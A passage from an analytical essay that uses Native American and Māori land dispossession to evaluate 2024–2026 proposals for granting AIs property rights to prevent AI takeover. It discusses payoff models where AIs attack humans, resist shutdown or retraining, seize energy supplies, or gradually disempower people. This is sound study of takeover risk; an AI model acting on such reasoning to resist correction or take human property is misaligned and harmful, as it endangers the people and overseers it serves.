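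The historical counts fit the model fairly well. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and battles increased sharply after the Civil War. Anderson also used a regression to estimate the effect of the two wars that enlarged the army. He found almost 11 more battles a year after the Mexican War and about 25 more after the Civil War (quoted in Birzer, 2017, *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*). He argues that this happened because full-time officers, and the officials behind them, advanced their careers by fighting.

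The army probably made war more likely, but these figures can't show how much of the increase it caused, because other things changed while the army was growing. The white population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Prospectors found gold, and railways brought settlers to the Plains, where hunting peoples moved with the bison and had less clearly defined land rights.

The army also predated the 1840s. In 1791 a coalition of Native nations in the Ohio country killed more than 600 American soldiers in one morning. Windisch (2018) argues that this defeat persuaded politicians who had feared a standing army that the country needed one. The Native military strength that had forced the United States to negotiate also gave it a reason to arm.

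One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that an AI would have to consider what it would lose by fighting people, breaking whatever laws were in place, and making other AIs distrust it. Even small losses would be enough to deter it if they exceeded the gain. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it has nothing to gain by doing so. Others replied that an AI with advanced enough technology could kill everyone and lose almost nothing. Anderson and McChesney's work suggests another problem with the argument, since whoever decides to attack may not be the one who bears the losses.

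### Formally legal sales

Counting treaties as trade also makes the early period look more voluntary than it was. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an article from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that Americans had paid some $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century. But the legal scholar Stuart Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that no sharp line separated voluntary sales from conquest. Colonists and their governments usually bought land, but as they grew stronger they also set the rules for these sales.

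One of those rules began partly as a protection. In the Royal Proclamation of 1763, Britain recognized the land west of the Appalachians as Native territory and banned private purchases there. Only the Crown could buy, and only at a public meeting with the people concerned. Chiefs from 24 nations agreed to this at Niagara the next year. Congress passed a similar rule in 1790. The restriction made fraud harder, but it also left Native sellers with only one lawful buyer, which usually lowers the price a seller gets.

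*Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) further weakened the position of Native nations. Johnson's side had bought land in Illinois from Native nations in 1773 and 1775, and M'Intosh had bought his from the federal government in 1818. No Native nation was a party to the case. The Supreme Court ruled for M'Intosh. Until then, most officials had treated Native nations as owners of their land, but Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that they were its rightful occupants and that European "discovery" had ended their power to sell it to whomever they pleased.

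In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), the economists Carlos, Feir and Redish tried to measure how settlement affected land transfers. They used data on when a Native nation first ceded land in each of 1,855 present-day counties, and on how many settlers lived in that county and in neighboring ones. They found that even a few settlers in a neighboring county made a cession more likely in the following decade. The political scientist Arthur Spirling analyzed the wording of nearly 600 agreements with Native nations and found that it became steadily harsher over the nineteenth century. If Native property rights had been secure, growing demand for land should have let the owners hold out for better terms.

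Many of the settlers were squatters on Native land. An 1807 law banned this and let the president use troops to remove them, but presidents rarely did. Squatters could vote or soon would be able to, and from 1830 Congress repeatedly gave them the first right to buy the land they had occupied, at the minimum price.

Neither side could fully control its own people. American generals made treaties with Navajo leaders who had no power to stop young men in other bands from raiding. The United States had a president, courts and an army, but it could not or would not keep its citizens within the boundaries it had set.

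The United States was least likely to keep its promises when the land was valuable. In 1851 more than 100 California nations signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. California's senators objected that some of the reserved land contained gold. One of them, John Weller, said that the whole army could not keep miners out once digging there became profitable. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the California nations lost the land without compensation.

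### The Cherokees in court

The Cherokees did almost everything Americans had told them would keep them safe. By the 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some owned plantations worked by enslaved people. Georgia wanted their land anyway, and wanted it more after prospectors found gold there. The state declared that its laws applied on Cherokee land and began dividing the land into lots.

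In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorized the president to offer eastern nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The House vote was 102 to 97, so the Act would have failed if three members had switched sides. Missionaries had campaigned hard against it, as had women across the North, who sent petitions although they could not vote.

In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokees' case, on the ground that they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign one. But in 1832 the Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. That case concerned a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokees without a state license.

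Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. He wrote to a friend that the decision had "fell still born". The missionary went free in 1833 only after asking the governor for clemency.

In December 1835 federal negotiators signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group of Cherokees who had no authority to sell. The treaty exchanged between 7 and 8 million acres of Cherokee land for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The elected chief, John Ross, submitted a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers drove most of the Cherokees from their homes, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards.

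A count of treaties and battles like Anderson and McChesney's would record this as one treaty and no battle.

### Was removal a mistake?

Assadi accepts that the treatment of Native Americans came closer to total expropriation than most conquests did. In *The case for AI property rights* he argues that it is weak evidence about how rational AIs would act, because taking everything was against American interests. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native people to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could sell the rest. Andrew Jackson broke the deal, out of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers out. Assadi thinks this made other Native nations distrust American offers and led to longer and more expensive wars.

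Some of the costs he describes were very high. The Seminoles in Florida refused to leave, and the war that followed lasted from 1835 to 1842. It killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost at least $30 million, twice the price of the Louisiana Purchase, and hundreds of Seminoles never left. Access Genealogy, a family-history website, lists 41,122 soldiers for the Florida war and 3,926 for the Cherokee removal.

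But the land was valuable too. The historian Claudio Saunt estimates that the government roughly broke even, spending about $75 million on removing eastern nations and taking in slightly more from selling their land. Most of the profit went to private citizens. Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery, and nearly every adult white man in the state entered. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found in 2016 that a winning ticket was worth close to the median wealth at the time. In 1859 Alabama and Mississippi, where the Creeks, Choctaws and Chickasaws had held most of the land, grew about two-fifths of American cotton, nearly all of it with slave labour.

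So whether removal was in "American interests" depends on which Americans are meant. It was an excellent deal for a white Georgian who won land in the state's lottery, but a poor one for a taxpayer in Vermont. Georgia's voters had a good financial reason to support removal, and didn't have to be stupid or unusually hateful to do so.

The damage to the country's reputation is harder to find. The Senate ratified roughly 200 more treaties with Native nations after 1830, though this doesn't mean that those in the West trusted the United States. Many had heard what happened in the East, but they were losing the bison or facing settlers they could not stop, and they preferred a doubtful promise to none. A bad reputation hurts the stronger side much less when the weaker side has nobody else to deal with. The later wars on the Plains also had more immediate causes. The Santee Sioux in Minnesota sold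 24 million acres in 1851 and went to war in 1862, after the government did not make its payments and their crops failed.

Americans' confidence that their own property was secure seems to have survived as well. Assadi predicts that if AIs robbed all humans, every AI would fear being next. Carlos and colleagues describe nearly the opposite in the United States, where settlers' property rights grew stronger while those of Native nations grew weaker. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1840, two years after the army marched the Cherokees west, that no people in the world loved property more keenly than the Americans. Settlers could clearly distinguish themselves from the people who were losing land, and few of them thought they might one day lose their own.

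Assadi can reply, as he does about Tasmania, that the two sides had never shared one legal order. This is partly true, since Native nations had their own governments and most of their members were not citizens. But the Cherokees had federal treaties and a favorable Supreme Court ruling, and settlers still didn't see an attack on Cherokee property as a threat to their own. To protect humans, a legal order shared with AIs would have to include humans so fully that AIs saw an attack on human property as a threat to their own.

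### Jefferson's alternative

Jefferson's policy was also harsher than Assadi's contrast suggests. In 1792 he had warned that war over a few settlers' illegal claims would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". But in 1803, as president, he wrote privately to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that government trading posts would sell goods on credit and that he would be glad to see influential Native leaders run into debt. When their debts grew larger than they could pay, "they become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands".

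The tactic worked on the Choctaws, who in 1805 gave up about 4 million acres for $50,500, of which $48,000 went straight to their creditors, and a small annual payment. The price was a little over one cent an acre, at a time when the government's minimum for public land was $2 an acre. The sale is a real case of the danger that Sotala and Yampolskiy described, in which a clever AI leads someone to ruin through deals they agree to.

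Jefferson also considered removal. In the letter to Harrison, he wrote that if any tribe took up arms, the government might seize its whole country and drive the tribe across the Mississippi. In 1802 his administration had promised Georgia to buy out Native title within the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. Georgia's politicians spent the next thirty years demanding that the federal government keep this promise, which contradicted its treaties with the Cherokees.

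In his plan, Jefferson also wrongly assumed that people who farmed better would want less land. The Cherokees became less willing to sell as their farms improved. In 1823 their council told federal negotiators that it would not give up one more foot of land. By then they had sold most of the territory they had once claimed, and Georgia still wasn't satisfied.

When Filan pressed him on this in their AXRP conversation, Assadi described Jefferson's approach as a "semi-coerced sale" that would have left Native people with perhaps a tenth of their land. He thought it was economically rational, though not necessarily just. He also said that if people denied AIs all rights and a war followed, humans might "end up like the Cherokees", with something, but less than they were owed. If Jefferson's policy is the rational one, a rational AI might take nine-tenths of what humans own and pay very little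 for it.

Filan also worried that property rights are hard to restore once somebody breaks them. He imagined that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take human property. If 200 such AIs decided independently, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one would try, and after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi thought AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers in Cherokee country, but Filan pointed out that the United States would have found it hard to police Andrew Jackson.

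### After the treaties

Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented having to pay for agreements that only the Senate could approve. After that, Native nations had even less control over the terms.

The Dawes Act of 1887 broke up reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and let the government sell the "excess" to white settlers. According to American Heritage, its supporters promised that Native people would join white society and that settlers would never have to live under tribal governments. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 50 million in 1934, when Congress stopped the policy. Most of the lost land was "excess", and much of the rest had belonged to individual owners who sold it cheaply, lost it to fraud or could not pay the taxes on it.

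The Act suggests that individual legal title would not be enough to protect humans. Owners of allotments had deeds that any American court would recognize, but they lost their land anyway, often because they were poor and their neighbors understood the tax and credit system better.

In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a Native nation and that judges would not question Congress's reasons.

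The Lakota and their allies, whom Americans called the Sioux, eventually won a case of this kind. In 1868, after they had forced the army to abandon three forts, a treaty guaranteed them a large reservation that included the Black Hills. The treaty allowed them to sell land only if three-quarters of the adult men agreed. An army expedition confirmed in 1874 that there was gold in the hills, and many miners came. Congress cut off food rations until the Lakota gave up the hills, and in 1877 it took about 7.3 million acres, although only roughly a tenth of the men had signed.

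The Lakota first sued in 1923. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the government owed them compensation, which came to about $106 million with interest. They refused the money because they want the land. The unclaimed money has since grown to well over $1 billion.

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress had never abolished the reservation it promised the Creeks when it moved them west. The reservation covers about 3 million acres, including much of Tulsa. Oklahoma's courts then applied the same reasoning to the Cherokees and others, which brought the total to about 19 million acres. The ruling took away much of the state's power to prosecute Native people there but did not change who owned the land. Two years later, the Court restored some of the state's power by allowing it to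 prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native victims.

In a 2021 study in Science, Justin Farrell and colleagues compared the historical and present-day land of hundreds of Native American peoples and found that it had shrunk by 98.9 percent. About 42 percent of the peoples in their historical records had no recognized land left, and the rest held an average of 2.6 percent of their former area. The 98.9 percent figure counts land once for each people that used it, so the share of the country's surface they lost is somewhat lower. The remaining lands are also hotter and drier on average than the historical ones, and less likely to have oil and gas beneath them.

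Farrell's figures count only land, and the Native American population has recovered. The census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900, and in 2020 nearly 10 million Americans identified as Native, alone or with another race. But Assadi's claim that total expropriation is rare looks weak for land in the United States, where taking nearly all of it from Native Americans did not prevent economic growth or secure property for everyone else.

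### New Zealand

Optimists might prefer the case of New Zealand, because it began with a treaty between the British Crown and most of the country's Māori chiefs. When the chiefs began signing the Treaty of Waitangi in February 1840, the country had about 80,000 Māori and only about 2,000 settlers. In the English text the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, uses a weaker word for what they gave up and promises them full authority over their lands. Both texts gave the Crown the first right to buy land, much like the rule of 1763.

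At first the treaty didn't protect Māori much better than American treaties had protected Native nations. In 1848 the Crown bought more than 13 million acres of the South Island for £2,000. By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. War broke out in 1860, and the government confiscated over 3 million acres, including land belonging to people who had not fought, though it later returned some. A new court then replaced collective ownership with titles in the names of a few individuals, whom buyers could approach one at a time. In 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity". Māori owned about four-fifths of the North Island in 1860 and little more than a quarter by 1910.

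But Māori kept some political power. They had reserved seats in parliament from 1867, and they remained a much larger share of the population than Native Americans did. After years of protest, parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear complaints about breaches of the treaty, and in 1985 it let the Tribunal examine events as far back as 1840. Parliament also wrote the treaty's principles into a 1986 law on state companies. The next year the Court of Appeal used that law to stop the government from transferring land to those companies without safeguards for Māori claims.

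The government has since returned some land, apologized and paid more than NZ$2 billion in settlements. These payments are small compared with the losses. In 1995 the Waikato tribes received NZ$170 million, about 1.4 percent of the around NZ$12 billion at which they valued the confiscations. In April 2025, after huge protests, parliament voted 112 to 11 against a bill that would have narrowed the treaty's legal meaning. Māori still depend on parliament, but they vote for its members and sit in it themselves.

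### What made the law protect anyone

Native nations got their best terms when breaking the law would have hurt the other side. The early United States was short of money, had almost no army and feared that Native nations would ally with Britain or Spain. Carlos and colleagues describe how it had concluded by 1790 that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. The Lakota had similar leverage when they won their treaty of 1868. This protection weakens as the people it protects lose relative power, so it would not help humans for long if AIs kept improving.

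Usefulness lasted longer in the north, where the fur trade ran for two centuries, but it failed once outsiders wanted the land for farming.

Allies inside the stronger society nearly stopped the Removal Act, and they helped some people avoid removal after it passed. Several hundred Cherokees stayed in North Carolina with the help of William Holland Thomas, a white merchant whom a Cherokee leader had adopted. He bought land for them in his own name, partly with their money, because the state did not clearly recognize their right to own it. When he went bankrupt, his creditors tried to take the land, and the Cherokees needed a federal lawsuit to keep it. Their descendants still live there today.

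Native communities in Michigan did better than most. Carlos and colleagues think the main reason was that the soil and climate made Michigan's land less attractive than Georgia's. Officials urged the communities to move west in the 1830s, but only 651 of about 8,000 people went. By 1850 some 6,000 lived on reservations or on land they had bought at public auctions, using the government's payments for land they had already given up. Buying land under the settlers' own rules also helped them.

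Courts helped only when other officials obeyed them, and officials have obeyed more readily when little land was at stake. In the 1970s the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot peoples used the 1790 law on land sales to claim well over half of Maine, because Congress had never approved the treaties that took it from them. Judges took the claim seriously enough to alarm state officials. The settlement of 1980 gave the two peoples and a smaller neighboring band $81.5 million, part of it to buy up to 300,000 acres from willing sellers, and Congress cancelled the rest of their claim. *Worcester* required Georgia in 1832 to leave a people in possession of land that thousands of voters were waiting to occupy, and no modern ruling has required as much of Americans.

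## 2024 to 2026: proposals to protect humans by giving AIs property rights

Native nations got their best terms from American law when breaking that law would also have hurt other Americans. Since 2024, several writers have proposed deliberately creating the same situation with AIs before they become stronger than humans. They would let AIs own property and make contracts under the same law as people, so that AIs would lose something if the law collapsed. Hanson had hoped that robots would need law among themselves and that the same law would protect human retirees. The more recent writers try to explain why shared law would protect humans.

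### What happens without rights

The most detailed proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which the Virginia Law Review published in 2026. Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI as its maker's property. Suppose a company finds that its AI shares only 40 percent of the company's goals. A replacement that shared 80 percent would be worth much more, so the company has good reason to shut the first AI down or retrain it. The AI can't offer to pursue its own goals in its spare time, because the company owns all its time and everything it earns. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side. The AI therefore has a reason to disable humans in general, not only its owner.

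In their model each side can either attack or leave the other alone. The AIs' payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side also attacks. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000.

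The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order follows from assuming that war destroys a lot, that the winner takes what is left, and that attacking is better than waiting to defend. Salib and Goldstein focus on moderately powerful AIs, which might win a war against humans but could not count on it. They set aside weaker AIs, which people can switch off, and much stronger ones, which would have no need to bargain.

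Threatening to punish AIs would not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed would do little

One possible answer is to give AIs the kind of protection that cruelty laws give some animals. The law might forbid owners to delete an AI needlessly or change its goals against its will, but still let them make it work for them all the time. In the model, an AI that obeys under these rules gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because war would bring it only 1,000.

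This peace lasts only while humans exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them but only 3,000 by staying peaceful.

It is also fragile. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it could expect from war, and humans must get more than the 3,000 they would have if they left the AI alone, so together they need more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no set of protections could satisfy both sides, even though the original dilemma would be just as bad.

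AIs would also have little reason to believe the promise, because each protection takes something from humans, who would gain by withdrawing it later. Salib and Goldstein say that people have a spotty record, at best, of kindly granting others rights that go against their own interests, and give factory farming as their example.

Here the AIs are in the position of the animals, and humans are the stronger side that can't be trusted. The same reasoning is just as worrying for humans if the roles are reversed. If AIs became much stronger and promised only not to harm people, they would give something up by keeping that promise and gain nothing in return.

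### Replacing one war with many trades

A sale is different because both sides gain from it. For instance, humans might supply computing power, and an AI might design a vaccine in return. Each side would be tempted to take what the other provides without delivering its own part, but a court can remove that temptation by making whichever side cheats pay damages.

Salib and Goldstein concede that humans and AIs could not protect themselves simply by signing a contract not to destroy each other. If one side broke it, there might be no court or plaintiff left to enforce it. Courts could enforce contracts for ordinary sales because the stakes are small enough. AIs would also need property rights, so that they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue people who damaged them. Without the right to sue, an AI could be forced to accept a human's offer under threat of damage.

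In the model, each honest trade earns each side 3, while a successful attack earns 5,000 but can happen only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001.

That result depends on how the AI values the future. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less to it than the one before, because it is impatient or thinks that trade might stop, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 in total. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for this would generally just mean more rounds of trade. But if the value of each trade falls by more than 0.06 percent a round, no number of rounds is enough.

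The model also assumes that an attacker gives up everything it has earned from trade. An AI would more likely keep its earnings and add whatever it seized. It would then compare the gains from attacking only with the gains from future trade, so a long peaceful history would not protect humans once the AI expected trade to end.

Even if trade is worth more than war, the two sides could still fight out of mutual fear. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to an AI. Trading is then its better choice only if it thinks humans are more than 50 percent likely to keep the peace. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein want people to grant these rights early, while AIs are still weak and people could safely exploit them, because giving up that profit would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

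There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could cheaply replace the other's workers with machines.

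### If human work loses its value

Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal fails once people have nothing to sell. They think this could take a long time, depending on what AIs are short of. If chips are scarce and electricity is plentiful, an AI might pay people to look after its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If energy is scarce, every human uses up some of what the AI needs most. They expect that AI to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

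So their hope, like the economists' hope for human wages, weakens as factories make more chips.

Rights could also help AIs become rich and strong enough to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein answer that moderately powerful AIs without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the war. But they admit that delay could leave people worse off, because people might have beaten the moderately powerful AIs but would have no chance against later ones.

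They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to report to regulators. AIs would also get no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. The threat of a fine can deter an AI that owns property, but only if regulators can detect violations.

They also suggest that people keep a way to cripple production of advanced chips in an emergency. That would hurt AIs far more than people, so it resembles Omohundro's weak system that destroys the key to its own energy. Humans might be able to do this, unlike scrambling starlight.

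### Owners who do no work

Assadi's proposal doesn't depend on people being useful. In his conversation with Filan on AXRP, he described a future in which AIs do all the work and humans live on income from land and companies. People could own almost anything except the AIs. He would give property rights to AIs with consistent, lasting goals, but he thought the AIs of early 2026 did not yet qualify. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

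Assadi argued that AIs would leave idle human owners alone because each AI would fear being robbed next. He mainly explains why the other 49 states don't rob Alaska the same way. Filan thought the comparison was weak because Alaskans do useful work, would fight back and are much like other Americans. Humans in Assadi's future might have none of these advantages.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi says he thinks AIs could respect property without human instincts. He points out that hunter-gatherers typically make a successful hunter share the kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. In his view, secure property became normal because large societies can't work without it, so AIs in a large economy would need it too.

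Assadi compares the AIs' reasoning to Martin Niemöller's poem about failing to speak out when the Nazis came for other people. Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, supported Hitler at first and became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi takes this as a warning that attacks on rights spread. It also shows that Niemöller became afraid late, since he had not objected while he thought the attacks would stop at other people.

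Assadi's main evidence that seizing property ruins those who seize it is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921. They nationalized industry without compensation, seized crops from peasants and banned private trade. On AXRP he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people.

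Russia was also coming out of a world war and fighting a civil war, so the policy did not cause all of this. The bigger problem for Assadi is that the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. To support his argument, he needs a case where taking property from people who did no work frightened everyone else.

Japan's land reform is a closer test, and it counts against him. Between 1947 and 1949, under American occupation, the government made landlords sell more than a third of the country's farmland, which it resold to the farmers who worked it. It paid the landlords at fixed prices, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless, though the landlords kept their homes and their votes. Other owners kept investing, and from the mid-1950s Japan's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for almost two decades. Landlords were easy to tell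 apart from farmers and factory owners, so other owners had little reason to expect the same treatment.

### Where AIs might draw the line

Assadi gives reasons to doubt that current property law would give way to ownership by a single superintelligence, by AIs with superhuman coordination, or by AIs alone.

A single owner becomes likely if AI research speeds itself up. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the key number is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one and fizzles out if it is below one. Assadi thought there was maybe a 50 percent chance that it had recently been above one. But he expected chips and new data to run short as progress accelerated, so he put the chance of a software explosion at only 5 to 10 percent. He made that guess in January 2026, and it should rise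 if AIs turn out to be speeding up AI research substantially.

Some writers imagine AIs coordinating almost perfectly by sharing their code to prove their intentions, but Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs might also build another AI together, a "treaty bot", to enforce an agreement. He thinks this could fail if one party hid a back door in the bot or lacked the skill to inspect it.

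Assadi responds to the possibility of a rule that only AIs may own things by arguing that most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war. He expects groups that include both humans and AIs, but worries that enslaving AIs would set all of them against all humans. He cites Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who had been enslaved, ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. Dessalines spared many Poles and Germans, which fits Assadi's view that the grievance determined who was in danger. But AIs without a grievance could still tell humans apart from themselves, and Georgia's settlers wanted Cherokee land even though the Cherokees had not enslaved them.

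On AXRP, Filan suggested that AIs could instead agree to rob only those who produce nothing, which would keep every working AI safe. Assadi answered that AIs working today will eventually become obsolete. If there are weak, medium and strong AIs, the weak ones will eventually live on savings, just like the humans. This partly answers the objection that no AI will ever become human, because an AI might still end up in the same economic position.

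That reply works only if better AIs keep arriving and older ones can't upgrade themselves indefinitely. Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade themselves indefinitely too, if AIs could. Filan thought it would be harder for humans, since designers can build an AI to be easy to upgrade and nobody designed the human brain.

They also discussed a case in which the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work and never become obsolete. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans being robbed. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker AIs' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves, which the states invading Alaska could not do with Alaskans. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might blow up their own data center first, and that simple, repetitive jobs might always suit small models.

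These replies protect weaker AIs better than they protect people. The strongest AIs could promise not to rob the weaker ones, or offer them a share of what they take, and rob only humans. What happened to humans would then depend on whether the weaker AIs believed the promise.

### How much risk would be left?

Assadi put the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, and thought it might be twice as high if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that very rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy. He gave a software explosion about the same 5 to 10 percent chance, so he seems to think little would go wrong in a slow takeoff, which is hard to accept unless nearly all his replies to Filan are correct.

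Neither proposal protects humans if their work is worthless and the AIs act as one. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as one player, partly because many copies of the same AI might act together. Their argument can therefore work with a single AI, but only while humans have something to trade. Assadi's argument can work even if humans are useless, provided there are many AIs that don't fully trust one another.

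Assadi also hopes that rights would push companies to build better AIs. If an AI could demand wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building an AI that wanted to give it some of those wages. He compares unsafe AI to slavery in Virginia, where a revolt endangered everyone but each slaveholder bore only part of the risk. After Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, the state legislature debated ending slavery but kept it and passed harsher laws.

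Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to give away its wages could probably train it to be safe in other ways. Assadi replied that later AIs might drift from the values of the first ones, and people would then need property law. If companies couldn't train AIs to give away their wages, they would have less reason to build AIs, so he accepted that his proposal would partly work as a pause on AI development.

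### After the first theft

Filan's worry about a chain of thefts, raised earlier in connection with the Cherokees, applies even if most AIs want to keep the law. Assadi hopes that AIs would police one another, but each AI with property would prefer to leave the punishing to others. All of them would benefit from punishing a thief, but only the AIs that did the punishing would bear the burden.

Salib and Goldstein cite a case where robbery did alarm other traders, as Assadi would predict. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they owned and used the money to find more victims. Anyone who had lent to an arrested merchant lost the loan, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants. The damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition, which lasted until 1821. The inquisitors kept the property, and most of the damage fell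 on other people.

### Taxpayers and pensioners

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared AIs to working taxpayers and humans to pensioners. He estimated that Americans with six-figure incomes give up roughly a fifth of their pay to support old people. These workers pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse, though few would choose to send that much to a 70-year-old stranger. Patel thinks AIs could support humans for the same reason, even without loving them.

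Hanson's retirees live on savings, but Patel's pensioners also depend on the government continuing to tax AIs on their behalf. Patel expects AIs to accept this at first because humans own the factories, chips and power stations. An AI company could try to build its own civilization in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing what already exists. He also warns against treating AIs like factory-farmed animals, because he thinks they might revolt and would be justified in doing so.

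The tax can't be higher than AIs will tolerate. Patel says that taxpayers might leave if the rate were 99 percent, and he worries about explosive growth moving to an "AI Somalia" with minimal taxes and no controls. AIs may have much better alternatives to staying than human taxpayers do. If moving abroad would cost an AI company 5 percent of its income, its home country can't safely set its tax rate much more than 5 percentage points above the lowest rate abroad. Countries competing for AI companies could push the rate down further, which would reduce human pensions.

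A reader commented on Patel's essay that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy. Britain fits this fairly well. From the 1870s, cheap imported grain reduced the rents that many landowners collected. Parliament introduced a new tax on large estates in 1894, and in 1911 it ended the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. Many families sold their land, though nobody seized it outright and some are still extremely rich.

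Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since most produce little and still have a lot of political influence. But every other voter is also human and has the personal stake in pensions that AIs would lack.

### Losing everything lawfully

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests why political power might follow economic power. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and let them vote. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Elections might continue for a while, but without the pressure that helped keep governments responsive.

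Oil states suggest that this is a real danger but not a certainty. Qatar's rulers get most of their revenue from oil and gas, and give their citizens generous benefits but little power. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Unlike AIs, though, the rulers of both countries are human and have relatives among the citizens.

The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require AIs to plan together. Companies replace workers with AIs because their competitors do, then use their profits to lobby for laws that make replacing workers easier. In the milder outcome, humans stay rich but lose influence. Suppose people own 90 percent of all wealth and it grows by 3 percent a year, while the AIs' 10 percent grows by 30 percent a year. After 20 years, without any theft, people are 80 percent richer but own only about 8 percent of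 all wealth. People could slow the decline in their share by investing in the fastest-growing companies, if those companies still accepted their money.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. With the help of modern tools, these peoples' art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but the peoples themselves remain marginal within the states around them. In the harsher outcome, AIs outbid humans for land and energy, as Moravec feared, and suppliers stop making things that only humans need. People would then be like cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

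Assadi accepts that AIs will eventually own most property, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. He doesn't see this as a reason for war, and people with a small share of a huge economy could still live very well. Salib and Goldstein add that foreign companies have secure property in many countries where they can't vote, because taxing them to ruin would end profitable trade. That argument is much weaker for humans who don't work, because they would have no trade to withdraw. India's princes were in a similar position in 1971, when parliament stopped their guaranteed payments.

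*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Assadi's argument also relies on this assumption, since AIs that expected no better successors would have less reason to worry about becoming obsolete.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past governments have seized property and murdered their own citizens. But those governments still needed people, which left the people some influence and limited how long a regime could fail to meet their basic needs. War Communism, for example, ended because the Bolsheviks depended on the people whose property they were seizing. By March 1921 peasants were in revolt, workers in Petrograd had gone on strike and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base had mutinied, so Lenin replaced the seizure of crops with a tax.

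## 2025 and 2026: an economic model of when the strong take less than everything

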